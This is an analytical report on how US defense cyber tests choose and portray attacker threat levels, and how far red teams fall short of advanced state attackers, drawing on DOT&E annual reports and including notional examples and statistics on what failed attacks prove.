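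The meaning of "advanced" has also been uncertain since the Joint Staff added the extreme level above it. If the 2025 footnote follows the newer scale, red teams should imitate the GRU and need not attempt the stealth of the SVR. If the word still means the top level, as it did in 2018, they should portray an extreme attacker. The first reading is closer to the wording, but under it a system whose sponsor specified an extreme attacker would be tested against a weaker one. The older duty to portray the validated threat could prevent this, because intelligence reports on such a system would presumably describe the stronger attacker. It makes most sense to treat "advanced" as a minimum.

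### How the Joint Staff rates each system

The Joint Staff's method serves the people who write requirements. Under the Joint Staff guide of 2022, a sponsor makes four ratings and derives a fifth from them:

1. The mission type. The choices, according to SERC's *Developmental Test and Evaluation and Cyberattack Resilient Systems* (2022), slides from a Pentagon-funded systems engineering centre, are strategic, operational, tactical, mission support and other.
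2. The adversary threat tier, from nascent to extreme.
3. The cyber dependency level, which reflects how far the system relies on connections and data.
4. The impact level, which reflects the harm if an attacker disables or compromises the system.
5. The cyber survivability risk category, which the sponsor determines from the other four.

The risk category determines how much protection the sponsor asks for. The Joint Staff has ten cyber survivability attributes, general abilities that a secure system should have, and the sponsor uses the category to identify the ones that matter most. One attribute concerns keeping a known, approved configuration of all hardware and software. For another, the guide suggests requiring the developer to supply a machine-readable list of every component, so that analysts can check the supply chain. The sponsor turns the chosen attributes into performance requirements,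 which the Joint Staff wants in the contract.

The 2022 edition also has a category of zero, for equipment that processes no data, senses nothing and exchanges no information. The Joint Staff added advice on how a requirement for artificial intelligence, machine learning or unmanned operation could determine the dependency rating early, in the first requirements document. Presumably such a requirement raises the rating, since a trained model needs data and computing to work. The requirement doesn't affect the threat tier, which describes the enemy.

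The threat level is one of several factors, and the Joint Staff expects sponsors to weigh protection against cost, schedule and other kinds of performance. A sponsor can reasonably accept a lower level for a system that few enemies would want to attack or whose loss would do little harm.

The method also applies to fewer programmes than one might expect from the testing office's rule. It was compulsory only for requirements that went through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), the department's process for approving joint requirements, although the services also used it elsewhere. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to close JCIDS in August 2025, so the obligation has probably lapsed. OPTEVFOR still listed the 2022 guide among its policies two months later. OPTEVFOR's testers check a system against any survivability attributes it has, and judge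 whether it can survive an attack even if it has none.

### A system specified at one level and tested at another

Suppose the Army buys a spare-parts system for a brigade with 80 vehicles. Mechanics order parts on tablets, and a server passes the orders to depots. The sponsor classifies the system as mission support and rates the attacker as moderate, the dependence on networks as high and the impact of a failure as moderate. The contract requires the brigade to keep at least 64 vehicles fit to drive while a moderate attacker targets the system. But in the adversarial assessment, the red team portrays an advanced attacker.

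| What happens in the test | Vehicles fit to drive | Sponsor's requirement (moderate) | Brigade's ability to cope with an advanced attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The red team deletes orders through a published flaw that nobody had repaired | 50 | Failed, since even a nascent attacker could do this | Not adequate |
| The red team forges orders, using knowledge of the system that takes a long intelligence effort to gather | 58 | No failure shown | Not adequate |
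| The red team tries both attacks and the defenders contain them | 70 | Met, as far as the test goes | Adequate against these attacks |

In the first case the choice of level makes no difference, because the system has failed by the sponsor's standard as well as the testing office's. The Army can hold the contractor to the contract.

The second case is more awkward because the contractor may have delivered exactly what the sponsor ordered, yet the brigade is six vehicles short and the testing office can fairly report that the brigade could not do its job. Nobody budgeted for a repair, because nobody had asked for protection against this attacker. The programme manager will feel that the test was unfair, but the brigade's commander will be glad to know about the weakness before a war.

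A sponsor who knows the rule can avoid the surprise by specifying an advanced attacker from the start, which costs more, or by accepting the gap and telling the users about it. The gap should be small for most joint systems, because Pitcher expected them to specify one of the top three levels, which are all within one level of "advanced".

### How a label becomes a test

The word "advanced" is too vague for a red team to plan from, so planners turn it into specific attacks in three stages, beginning with intelligence reports.

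In 2018, DOT&E told planners to cite the Computer Network Operations Capstone Threat Assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency's general account of what foreign hackers can do. It also told them to cite the threat documents that the responsible service has validated for the particular system. The main such document is now the Validated Online Lifecycle Threat (VOLT) report, which covers a single programme. Until a programme has a VOLT report, its sponsors use the Joint Staff's unclassified descriptions.

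The reports have not always been good enough. NDIA (2021), a defence industry association, published slides on the Joint Staff's method that described cyber threat intelligence as "disjointed and insufficient" to justify a programme manager's plans. This complaint came from people who wanted sponsors to adopt the method, and the slides give no count of programmes with poor reports. If the complaint is broadly right, a default level is useful partly because a planner whose report is thin or late still knows which attacker to prepare for.

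The threat level first affects the budget at the second stage, the master plan. DOT&E asked planners to point out unusual components, such as devices that pass data between networks of different classification, industrial controls and radio links. Planners also have to list any attack tools that the red team lacks and must develop. For example, many weapons carry messages between their parts on data lines that do not use internet protocols, and ordinary hacking tools do not work on them. A red team that finds this out a month before the test will not have time to build a tool, and will portray a weaker attacker than the stated threat level.

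In the third stage, the operational test agency writes the test plan, which must identify the specific threats that the red team will portray. Gilmore's checklist divides this requirement into two headings, the attack vectors (the routes into the system) and the enemy's intent. For the spare-parts system, the agency might choose a group resembling the GRU. The group's vectors would be guessed passwords and a contractor's maintenance laptop, and its intent would be to send parts to the wrong depots. The intent determines what the test measures, which here is the number of vehicles fit to drive.

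The attacker's intent can matter as much as the level. If the agency had chosen an advanced attacker who wants to steal the brigade's records, the red team might have copied every order without immobilising any vehicles. Both tests would portray an advanced attacker, but one would show a severe mission effect and the other almost none. A reader who sees only "tested against an advanced threat" can't tell which test took place.

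### The case for a single level

DOT&E published no argument for its rule in the planning advice. The best case for it, which draws on the office's other statements and on how strong attackers behave, goes roughly like this:

1. An operational test should show whether a unit can carry out its missions in the environment where it will have to operate.
2. That environment includes states with advanced hackers.
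3. Those hackers can attack modest systems as well as important ones, and often have reason to.
4. Nobody can reliably predict that they will leave a particular system alone throughout its service life.
5. A test against a strong attacker can also reveal what a weaker one could do, whereas a test against a weak attacker reveals little about a strong one.
6. Therefore, testers should portray an advanced attacker for every system.

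The first premise is Gilmore's account of the purpose of operational testing, and few people would dispute it. The second premise is hard to deny for weapons, since the United States prepares to fight such states. It also holds for many office systems, because foreign intelligence services steal personnel and financial records in peacetime.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Gilmore supported that premise in 2014 by arguing that any exchange of data, however brief, gives a skilled attacker an opportunity. The spare-parts server is of little interest to attackers in itself, but it connects to depots, which connect to other military networks. Isolating a system from outside networks doesn't justify a lower threat level either, because isolation mostly keeps out weak attackers and the strong ones remain a concern.

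A good objection to this premise is that strong hackers use their most advanced methods sparingly, as the Defense Science Board pointed out. Testers of a truck's armour do not fire anti-ship missiles at it, because no enemy would waste one on a truck. Similarly, an advanced attacker may well go after the spare-parts server, but probably with a stolen password. The premise therefore supports portraying an advanced attacker who chooses methods sensibly, but gives much less support to a red team that uses its rarest tools on every system.

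Sponsors choose a system's threat level early, and the system may then serve for decades. The definitions of the levels also change, so a tester who kept to a "moderate" level chosen in 2018 would have to portray an enemy that the current scale no longer describes.

Whether the fifth premise is true depends on how the test team runs the test. If the red team gets in through a weak password on the first morning and goes straight to the mission effects, the team won't learn how the system would have withstood harder attacks. If it spends the whole period on sophisticated methods, it may miss a simple flaw that an amateur could use.

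Programme managers want their systems to pass, and a lower threat level makes passing easier. If each programme could negotiate its level, the weakest programmes would have the most reason to argue for a lower one. A common level prevents this bargaining and lets the office compare systems when it reports to Congress.

### The complaint in Frank Kendall's article

One objection to this kind of testing comes from an unnamed programme executive officer, an official who runs a group of acquisition programmes. It appears in *Improving Acquisition From Within* (Kendall, 2016), in which Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief buyer, printed a selection of remarks from these officers. He edited the remarks lightly, left out the names and presented them "without comment", so he may or may not have agreed with this one.

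The official thought it "nearly impossible" for a programme to earn a rating of "survivable". The official said the test criteria were poorly defined, and a programme could meet its requirements and still fail because the testers set their own standards. The official also said the threat portrayal often exceeded the defending unit's capabilities, such as when a nation-state attacked a brigade, and gave too much weight to insiders and too little to layered defences. The official wanted standard rules of engagement, permission to use outside cyber protection teams, and reports about the programme under test instead of the whole network.

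This appeared in the summer of 2016, almost two years before the sentence about an advanced threat. Red teams must already have been portraying state attackers in at least some tests, so the 2018 rule probably mostly wrote down existing practice.

The official's complaint was that a brigade's own defenders could not cope with an attack by a state. This may be true, and a commander would need to know it, but it does not mean that a state would never attack a brigade. Whether the test was fair depends on whether the defenders would have to cope alone in war. Gilmore's 2014 memorandum already included defenders from outside the unit, and in 2018 DOT&E added that the defenders in a test should match those the unit would have in a real deployment. If testers left the brigade without help that it would get in war, the official was right about that test. If the help would not be there in war either,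 adding a protection team would only make the result look better.

The official had a stronger point about the criteria, and the second row of the table above is an example of it. A contractor can't build to a standard that appears only at the final test. The fixed threat level partly solves this, since programmes now know years ahead which attacker to expect. But they also need to know the criteria for passing, such as how many vehicles must stay fit to drive or how quickly defenders must react.

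Meeting the requirements may also mean less than the official implied, because often the only requirement was to comply with security rules. An independent standard was therefore of some use.

The official's remark that almost nothing passes raises a different worry, because a verdict that 95 systems in 100 receive hardly helps anyone tell a careful programme from a careless one. The threat level is not necessarily the cause of the failures, though. In slides also published by NDIA (2021), a Pentagon testing official reported that red teams "typically" break into accredited systems with low-level tactics. The slides contain no figures, and the official may have been generalising from memory. If the statement is accurate, most of these systems would have failed against a moderate attacker too, so lowering the level would have changed few verdicts.

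Another programme executive officer in Kendall's selection wanted configuration steering boards, the panels of senior leaders who adjust a programme's requirements as it develops, to adjust test plans as well. The officer objected to testers having "virtually unlimited authority" to impose costs that a service's operational leaders think unnecessary. The boards could also insist on tests that others had overlooked. This would make somebody explicitly responsible for the cost of testing, but it would also give more control over how hard the test is to a service that wants its new system. Congress gave the testing office its independence partly to prevent services from having that control.

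Gilmore returned to the subject a few weeks after the article appeared. In a memorandum of 27 July, quoted in Mishory (2016), *Gilmore calls on T&E community to help improve cybersecurity testing*, he called for better tools to emulate "the full range of potential threats" consistently. It isn't clear that he was replying to the complaint, but his phrase suggests that he still wanted to know, as he had in 2014, how systems fare against weak attackers as well as strong ones.

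Testing at a single level can serve that aim and would also meet the fairest part of the complaint. The red team would portray an advanced attacker, and the report would separate the losses that only such an attacker could cause from those that a moderate one could cause too. The programme manager would then learn whether the system met its specification, and the commander would learn what a stronger enemy could do. Both findings require a record of where each attack began and how difficult each step was.

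## Starting position, technique difficulty and what a result proves

People often conflate three things when they talk about the "level" of an attack in a test. The first is who the red team imitates, which the threat levels grade. The second is the starting position, where the attack begins. The third is technique difficulty, the training and support that a single step of the attack takes. These vary independently. For example, a GRU officer can log in with a stolen password, which takes almost no skill, and a clerk who has never hacked anything already has access that the GRU might spend months trying to gain.

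### Outsiders, nearsiders and insiders

An outsider starts with no access and must get in through an external connection, such as a public website, a radio link or another network. An insider has authorised access, usually an account. A nearsider, such as a visiting contractor or a cleaner in the command post, is close to the system but has no account on it.

"Nearsider" is the least settled of these terms. OPTEVFOR groups nearsiders with insiders because both cases usually require someone the unit at least partly trusts to turn against it. Contractors and cleaners, for example, are partly trusted: they may walk past a server every day without having a password for it.

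Any kind of attacker can hold the insider position, although the word "insider" suggests a particular kind of person. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, describes an insider threat as the potential for somebody to harm an organisation through authorised access to it or understanding of it, including by carelessness or accident. Testers care mostly about the access. A foreign hacker who steals a sergeant's password acts from the insider's position. A sergeant who leaves the army and loses the account is back outside, but still knows which server matters most.

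Gilmore's 2014 DOT&E memorandum defines the starting point as the point, inside or outside the system, from which the team begins a scan or a penetration attempt. Each attempt therefore has its own starting point. A red team that enters from the internet and then moves between machines has several in one test, and the record should contain all of them.

Planners look for these starting points in the hardware as well as the network. In its 2018 planning advice, DOT&E asks for diagrams that show indirect connections (such as a maintenance laptop or a device that carries mission plans to an aircraft) and physical access points (such as operator consoles and USB ports). OPTEVFOR's planners visit the site to confirm which of these an insider, a nearsider and an outsider could each use.

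The testing office's guidebook of February 2025 has testers examine all the relevant positions, because a result from one position doesn't show what would happen from another. If a red team spends two weeks trying to get through a firewall and fails, the test gives some evidence about the firewall but none about how the operators would cope with an intruder. Starting with an operator's account lets the team test the operators' response, but not the firewall. A position isn't relevant if no enemy could occupy it. A system with no outside connection may have no outsiders worth portraying, but it still has people who use it and people who work nearby.

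Some attacks also start from inside because tests are short. Gilmore wrote in DOT&E's memorandum asking for better emulation of threats, *Cybersecurity Operational Test and Evaluation Priorities and Improvements* (July 2016), that years of testing had shown a dedicated adversary with enough time can get in with compromised credentials. A red team without credentials may use up most of a short test looking for some. He told the agencies to obtain credentials from the system's operators and administrators, or to extend the test until the red team could find its own.

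The reasoning becomes clearer as a product of two probabilities:

P(mission effect) = P(access) × P(mission effect | access)

A test that begins with borrowed credentials measures only the last term. Gilmore in effect set P(access) close to 1, which is reasonable for a state that can keep trying for years but much less so for an amateur, who may give up after an afternoon. A severe mission effect in such a test is therefore good evidence of what insiders and determined states could do, but it doesn't show that an amateur on the internet could do the same.

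### Low, medium and high difficulty

The 2014 memorandum has testers grade every technique on a scale of three:

- Low: somebody without formal training or material support can carry it out. Gilmore's example is a script kiddie.
- Medium: it takes some formal training and material support, but not a high-level actor.
- High: only an actor with state-of-the-art training and ample material support can carry it out, for example a nation state.

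The same memorandum's checklist for test plans uses "novice", "skilled" and "expert" instead. Gilmore presumably meant the same grades, but a team that copies its form from the checklist will use different terms from a team that copies the data tables.

The grade describes the technique, not the people who use it. For example, the *Valid Accounts* entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists groups known to have logged in with somebody else's password. They include APT41, which the Joint Staff uses as an example of an advanced attacker, and Carbanak, which used bank employees' logins to send itself millions of dollars. In cyber tests from fiscal years 2014 to 2017, red teams also preferred stolen credentials to software vulnerabilities, according to a study reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine.

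The difficulty of an attack is also a poor guide to the damage it can do. In fiscal year 2022, DOT&E reported, based on assessments, major exercises and a small number of operational tests, that relatively simple cyber attacks by radio could cause major disruption to missions. A programme manager who assumes that sophisticated attacks do the most harm, and so repairs only the weaknesses behind "high" techniques, may leave the most damaging ones open.

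The criteria leave some room for argument because they don't separate finding a flaw from using it. Discovering an unknown flaw may take a skilled team months, but once somebody publishes a working tool, anyone can run it, and the technique's difficulty grade drops from high to low. AI agents probably lower grades too, since they supply some of the training that the criteria assume a person must have. Grades should therefore be dated, because an old test report may overstate how hard an attack is today.

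The memorandum is older than the five threat levels, so matching its difficulty grades to them takes some judgement. A nascent attacker can use low-difficulty techniques, and a limited attacker can use medium ones. High-difficulty techniques need at least a moderate attacker, the lowest level with a state's resources, and some will need a higher level.

### What carries over from one level to another

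Suppose a red team portraying an advanced attacker gets in with a manufacturer's default password that nobody changed. The team has found a weakness that even a nascent attacker could use. That conclusion depends on the difficulty of the technique, not on the level of attacker portrayed, so the record needs a difficulty grade for each step.

If a red team working at moderate level tries everything it can and fails, weaker attackers would probably fail too. The result does not show whether an advanced attacker would fail, because it may have a tool or a source of intelligence that the team lacked. DOT&E reported a result of this kind around 2016, when some programmes and networks had, for the first time, shown effective defences against red teams imitating attackers with limited capabilities. This was progress, but it did not show how the same networks would fare against an advanced attacker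 such as the GRU.

Both inferences depend on the assumption that each level has all the abilities of the levels below it. If A(k) is the set of techniques available to an attacker of level k, with nascent as 1 and extreme as 5, the assumption is

A(1) ⊆ A(2) ⊆ A(3) ⊆ A(4) ⊆ A(5).

For attackers who start from the same place, this is mostly sound. A state service can run any script that an amateur can download.

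A nascent attacker's success shows that more skilled attackers could do the same only if they share the same starting position. A supply clerk with a grudge is a nascent attacker by skill, but can delete a week of orders with a few clicks. An advanced attacker on another continent would first have to get into an account like the clerk's. Testers therefore need to state the level and the starting position together. "Nascent insider" and "advanced outsider" have no fixed order, since each can do things that the other can't.

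Starting positions are not perfectly nested either. An insider who works from home has an account but can't plug a USB stick into a console, which a cleaner with no account can do.

Specialists are a narrower exception. A small state that rents phone spyware, for example, may do better against a phone than a stronger all-round attacker.

Even where the assumption holds, it applies to one step of an attack, not the whole campaign. In early 2023, a red team from CISA (2024) simulated a state's hackers in a long, unannounced test against a federal civilian agency. It first got in by exploiting a known, unpatched vulnerability in a web server. If a ready-made tool for that flaw existed, an amateur could have taken the same step, but that doesn't show that an amateur could have stayed in the network undetected for as long.

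OPTEVFOR warned in the 2022 edition of its handbook that a simulated environment can have weaknesses that the real ship doesn't, and can lack some that the ship has. If a default password works in a laboratory simulation, testers can't conclude anything about any attacker until somebody confirms that it also works in the fleet.

### A notional command-and-control system

Suppose a brigade has a command-and-control system, software that shows the positions of friendly units on a map and carries orders to them. A server stands in the command post, technicians update it from a maintenance laptop, and the manufacturer offers help through a remote-support page. A red team portrays an advanced attacker and records these attempts:

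| Position | Technique | Difficulty | Result | Lowest level able to do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Log in to the support page with the default password, which gives an operator's permissions | Low | Succeeded | Nascent |
| Outsider | Exploit a published flaw in the support page | Low | Failed; technicians had repaired the flaw | None shown |
| Outsider | Send false messages over the brigade's radio link | High | Not tried; the radio was off-limits | Unknown |
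| Nearsider | Connect a small computer to a spare network socket and capture an operator's password | Medium | Succeeded | Limited |
| Nearsider | Load altered software from the maintenance laptop | High | Failed; the server rejected it | None shown |
| Insider | Delete unit positions with an operator's normal permissions | Low | Succeeded | Nascent |
| Insider | Forge orders in the system's own message format | High | Succeeded | Moderate |

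Deleting unit positions looks unremarkable on its own, because operators need to edit the map. The default password makes it serious, because an amateur on the internet can use it to get an operator's permissions and wipe the brigade's map.

An attack path is only as easy as its hardest step, and a system is only as strong as its easiest path. If ℓ is the lowest level able to perform a step, then

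level needed for a path = the maximum of ℓ over its steps,

level needed against the system = the minimum of that over all paths.

From outside, an attacker uses the password and then deletes unit positions. A nascent attacker can do both, so the answer is nascent. If the brigade changes the password, that path disappears. A nascent insider can still delete unit positions, but for anyone without an account, the easiest path left in the table starts at the network socket and requires a limited attacker who can get into the command post. The table then contains no successful path for an outsider, but that doesn't prove none exists.

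The formula gives a lower bound, because it ignores the work of combining the steps. An amateur may be able to perform every step without realising that they belong in one attack. Similarly, if the red team learned the message format for the forged orders from the programme's own documents, an enemy would first have to steal the format or work it out, which may take the intelligence effort of an advanced attacker. A rating of "moderate" is right for the technique but may be too low for the whole operation.

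The sequence of attempts matters too. In 2016 Gilmore asked red teams to develop methods ranging from hard to detect to easy to detect, and to use them in that order. The quiet attacks then reach defenders who have had no warning, and the noisy ones at the end show whether the defenders notice anything. This partly addresses the concern that a red team that gets in early through a weak password will never try anything harder. Here the team would try the forged orders before anything likely to raise an alarm.

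### How much a run of failures proves

A single successful attack shows that a weakness exists. Failed attacks only put an upper limit on how large a weakness might be, and that limit is often higher than people expect.

Suppose each attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the next. The probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a long run of failures unlikely, and at some value of p the run would occur only one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

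p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true success rate were above the bound, so many failures in a row would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean that the true rate is probably near the bound, or that it has a 95 per cent probability of being below it.

An enemy can also try again, so a commander cares more about the chance that at least one attempt succeeds than about the rate per attempt. If the true rate is at the bound, that chance is 1 − 0.05^(m/n) for m attempts. The last column below uses m = 10.

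| Failures in a row (n) | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance that an enemy at that rate succeeds within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 59 | 5% | 40% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% |

Five failures are thus compatible with an attack that works almost half the time. When m equals n, the formula always gives 95 per cent, so however many attempts a red team makes without success, the result can't rule out a 95 per cent chance that an enemy who tries the same number of times will get in. To give real reassurance, a red team has to try many more times than the enemy will, and few test schedules allow that.

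These figures are also optimistic, because real attempts are rarely independent. A software flaw is usually either present or absent, so if the technicians have repaired the flaw in the support page, running the same exploit thirty times gives roughly as much information as running it once. Suppose the red team's thirty failures were six attempts on each of five routes, and the team learned nothing new from repeating a route. Then n is 5, and the bound is 45 per cent instead of 9.5 per cent.

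The red team and the defenders also learn during the test. The red team gets better at attacking a system the longer it works on it, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. Defenders who catch an intrusion start watching more closely, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed. They might not stay that alert in normal operation, so repeated failures after the first alarm may reflect temporary alertness more than the system's security.

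The most damaging kind of dependence is a gap in the red team's own abilities, because it affects every attempt at once. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the team's tools simply don't work on this type of equipment, such as a weapon's internal data line, and otherwise each attempt succeeds with probability p. The probability of n failures is then

0.2 + 0.8(1 − p)ⁿ,

which never falls below 20 per cent, even if p is 1 and an attacker with the right tool would get in every time. Since 20 per cent is above the 5 per cent threshold, the upper bound on p is 100 per cent after five failures, and still 100 per cent after five thousand. More attempts don't help. The team has to show that its tools work, for instance by using them on similar equipment with a known flaw.

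Restrictions on the test have a similar effect. Under OPTEVFOR's rules, the programme office or the owner of the equipment can declare a component off-limits. Until the test ends, nobody may scan it, touch it or do anything else that could alter its state, though an enemy would be free to attack it. In 2016 Gilmore asked for every device outside the scope to count as a test limitation that somebody must assess. The notional brigade's radio would be one of these devices, and failed attacks on the support page, however many, could not make up for leaving it out.

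The bound weakens further over time. The attempts are a sample of the attacks available in the week of the test, and somebody may publish a new exploit a month later. Statisticians call the share of possible conditions that a test includes its coverage, and its chance of finding a flaw of a given size its power. Both ideas assume a fairly stable set of possible failures. *Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process*, an article from the test specialists' association ITEA, says they need some adjustment because cyber threats keep developing.

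For these reasons, a test team that reports failures does better to count distinct routes than individual attempts. "Thirty failed attempts" sounds like much stronger evidence than "five routes, all blocked, with the radio untested", although both could describe the same week of work.

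## What portraying an advanced attacker takes, and how close red teams come

Red teams often lack the abilities of the attackers they imitate, and when they do, even a long run of failed attacks is weak evidence that a system could withstand those attackers. DOT&E has told planners since 2018 to prepare for an advanced attacker in every operational test. But according to *Cybersecurity*, a chapter of DOT&E's fiscal year 2019 annual report, no red team could routinely portray one.

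### What an advanced portrayal needs

To portray an advanced attacker, a red team needs time, its own tools, knowledge of unusual hardware, enough people to run several operations at once, and the ability to stay hidden. It doesn't need most of these to portray a limited attacker, because a limited attacker goes after easy targets.

Red teams are most obviously short of time. An ordinary test or exercise lasts one or two weeks, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program*, a chapter of the annual report for fiscal year 2021. In that time the team has to find a way in, learn the network and reach something important, so it can't move slowly. The SolarWinds attackers had months of access. For exercises, DOT&E addresses the shortage with what it calls persistent cyber operations, in which a red team works quietly on a command's networks for a long period, then hands its access to the team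 that plays the enemy. By fiscal year 2016, these operations had found serious vulnerabilities that more than a decade of short exercises had missed, according to DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* for that year.

Giving the red team documents and credentials, as Gilmore allowed, saves time, but the defenders then lose the chance to notice an intruder who is still looking around.

Custom tools matter because security software recognises known hacking programs by their signatures, which are characteristic patterns in the code. In fiscal year 2023, a working group sponsored by DOT&E supported developing a way to change the signatures of red-team tools so that virus scans would miss them, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for that year. Some teams presumably had their own methods earlier, but the Joint Staff expects even a moderate attacker to customise its malware, so the teams' shared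 toolset must have been fairly basic.

Ordinary hacking tools are of little use against a weapon's data bus, an internal line often built to the military standard MIL-STD-1553, or against Link 16, a radio link for tactical data. DOT&E recommended in 2016 that the department pay for tools to test such equipment, and three years later testers were still developing them. To attack a data bus, a team needs someone who understands it and, in practice, a copy of the equipment to experiment on.

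A state can also attack several places at once and use what it learns in one to get into another. DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* for fiscal year 2018 describes how one red team's break-in at a command allowed a second team, playing the same enemy, to attack a different command. A test of one system by one team can't show this. Three red teams came closer to portraying such an attacker in 2023, when they worked for about six months on networks in several theatres to support exercises at Indo-Pacific Command and Transportation Command. They used real intelligence to choose specific targets.

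Stealth is the hardest ability to judge, because it depends on the defenders as well as the attacker. In 2016 DOT&E reported that red teams imitating moderate or weaker attackers routinely got into military networks and stayed there undetected for long periods. They often used stolen credentials and the network's own administrative tools, and the defenders had no sensors that could tell this from normal work. Hiding from such defenders doesn't prove that a team could hide from good ones. DOT&E's analysis of exercises from 2014 to 2017 found that defenders were getting better at detecting red teams, so a team that doesn't improve becomes easier to detect.

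The team also needs to know what the enemy does. The most useful intelligence on advanced adversaries is classified so highly that assessment teams can't fully imitate them, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal year 2022.

### Certification and authority to attack

Two documents govern the red teams. Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Manual 6510.03 (2013) covers their certification by the National Security Agency and the accreditation that lets them operate on military networks. DoD Instruction 8585.01 (January 2024) sets the Defense Department's policy on red teams. Later in 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Information Officer also issued policy and assigned responsibilities for cyber assessments across the department (Edwards, 2024, *Pentagon Defines Scope, Authorities of Cyber Red Teams*).

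Certification does not show that a red team can work at a particular threat level. In 2019 DOT&E listed eight certified teams, two each from the Air Force and the Army and one each from the Navy, the Marine Corps, the Defense Information Systems Agency and the NSA. In the same chapter, DOT&E wrote that several of them imitated enemy malware and methods well, but that most operated "at only the moderate-threat level or below".

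Certification also doesn't show that a team is still good. DOT&E reported that the skills of several certified teams had declined so far that it could no longer use them effectively in assessments, and that it was uncertain whether they would keep their certification. A test report that mentions an "NSA-certified red team" therefore shows that the team met a standard when the agency last examined it, but not which attacker the team could imitate during the test.

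Even a fully capable red team works under legal and safety restrictions that an enemy would ignore. DOT&E reported in 2019 that most exercises and tests did not let red teams cause major cyber effects.

### The testing office's evidence, 2016 to 2023

Most of the evidence on what red teams achieve comes from the testing office's own annual reports. According to the 2016 chapter, the outer defences of military networks had improved significantly against nascent and limited attacks, but red teams at moderate level or below still got in routinely. The department had therefore dealt with much of what an amateur could do, but a medium-sized state's hackers would probably still have succeeded.

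The same chapter describes a shortage of red-team staff. Demand for red teams had more than doubled over the previous seven years. Around 2009 the department had "an enviable share of master-level operators", but many then left for private companies that offered higher pay and a more relaxed workplace. DOT&E recommended that the services improve their certified teams so that the teams could portray attackers up to and including advanced states, which implies that at least some teams could not.

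In fiscal year 2018, red teams more often had trouble getting into networks or keeping the access they had gained. DOT&E thought this was happening both because defenders were improving and because the red teams were falling behind. One example was the Army's Threat Systems Management Office, whose red team took part in more than 200 events that year. The team met its objectives for portraying the threat in most cases, but it needed more time in a growing number of them. DOT&E attributed this partly to better defences and partly to the team having too little time to prepare the full range of attacks that the enemy it was imitating would use.

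Other teams were in a similar position. The best ones had too much work, and on several occasions no red team was available for an assessment. The teams had neither time nor money to develop new tools. DOT&E doubted whether they could provide the more advanced portrayals required by the assessments it planned for the following year. It described a gap between the red teams and the state hackers they were supposed to imitate.

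By 2019, the first full fiscal year after the 2018 planning advice, DOT&E described the gap as "widening". The office monitored more than 60 operational cyber tests across 36 acquisition programmes and found that, in most of them, the threats portrayed were significantly more limited than those an advanced adversary would pose. This finding from actual operational tests is the clearest public evidence that the attacker level achieved in tests differs from the level required.

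DOT&E still considered the moderate portrayals useful because they exposed many vulnerabilities and put defenders under pressure. But it pointed out that moderate attackers are not the reason the department buys its most expensive weapons.

Two years later, the office compared what the intelligence agencies reported about advanced attackers with what the department could imitate. The most frequent gaps were:

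- too little time on the network;
- limited sets of tools;
- weaknesses in the teams' tactics and techniques;
- unrealistic rules of engagement;
- no planning of a coherent campaign from start to finish.

Only some of these are the red teams' fault. A highly skilled team with two weeks and unrealistic rules will still produce a weak portrayal, and hiring more people would not change that. Persistent operations could give teams more time, but they were mostly short of people too. In fiscal year 2021 DOT&E paid for them at six commands and admitted that they were "more 'part-time' than persistent" because there were so few planners and operators.

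In fiscal year 2022 DOT&E called the gap "large" and repeated the same list of causes. It had limited data on whether forces could keep carrying out their missions under attack by an advanced adversary. At two or more commands that had strengthened their networks, red teams could not break in or move around even when they had access to the network. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that an advanced attacker would also have failed, because DOT&E thought few red teams could imitate one.

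The 2023 report is more mixed. Several commands had made their exercises more realistic, and DOT&E imitated more advanced adversaries in selected events. Red teams that got past the outer defences generally succeeded. But the teams were still short of staff and money, and had lost many of their journeyman and master-level operators over several years. DOT&E expected replacing them to take "many years and significantly more resources". It was also only beginning to prepare the teams to attack machine-learning systems.

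This evidence has weaknesses. DOT&E did not publish a count of teams by threat level or its criteria for assigning teams to levels, and the detailed reports are classified. Much of the evidence comes from exercises on live networks rather than tests of new systems, although the same teams often do both. DOT&E was also asking for more money for red teams, which gave it a reason to emphasise the shortage. But it approves the test plans and pays for the exercise assessments, so publicly admitting that the portrayals were too weak reflected badly on its own work. The complaint is also more persuasive because DOT&E repeated it consistently for so many years.

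As part of its proposed solution, DOT&E began a project in 2023 to buy tools that would automate some of the teams' routine tasks, possibly using artificial intelligence. The tools would probably ease the teams' overbooking first. They would help less with stealth or knowledge of a particular data bus, which require scarce specialists.

### The 2024 and 2025 reports and the staff cuts

The executive summaries of the next two annual reports rate whether testing was adequate but don't give the level that red teams reached. According to DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal year 2024, testing was adequate for 18 of the 28 systems the office assessed, partially adequate for four and inadequate for six. The reasons for the lower ratings included not testing against all relevant threats, including cyber threats. For 2025, DOT&E rated testing adequate for 16 of 26 systems, partially adequate for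 six and inadequate for four. The limitations that year included networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testing.

A grade of "adequate" covers the whole test, including missiles and reliability, and it doesn't guarantee that the red team reached the advanced level. DOT&E graded 66 per cent of tests as adequate in fiscal years 2016 to 2023. That period includes 2019, when the office found that most cyber tests portrayed too weak an attacker. Some tests must therefore have been graded adequate even though the attacker portrayed was well below advanced, unless nearly all the cyber tests with weak attackers that year were among the minority with lower grades.

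The same uncertainty affects the office's verdicts on survivability, which is a system's ability to withstand attacks of every kind. In 2025 DOT&E judged six of 12 systems survivable, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. Systems may have improved, but the red teams may also have been weaker, or the office may have evaluated easier systems. The rise could also be chance, because if the true rate were still 30 per cent, six or more of 12 systems would be judged survivable about 12 per cent of the time. To choose between these explanations, a reader would need to know what level of attack each system had survived.

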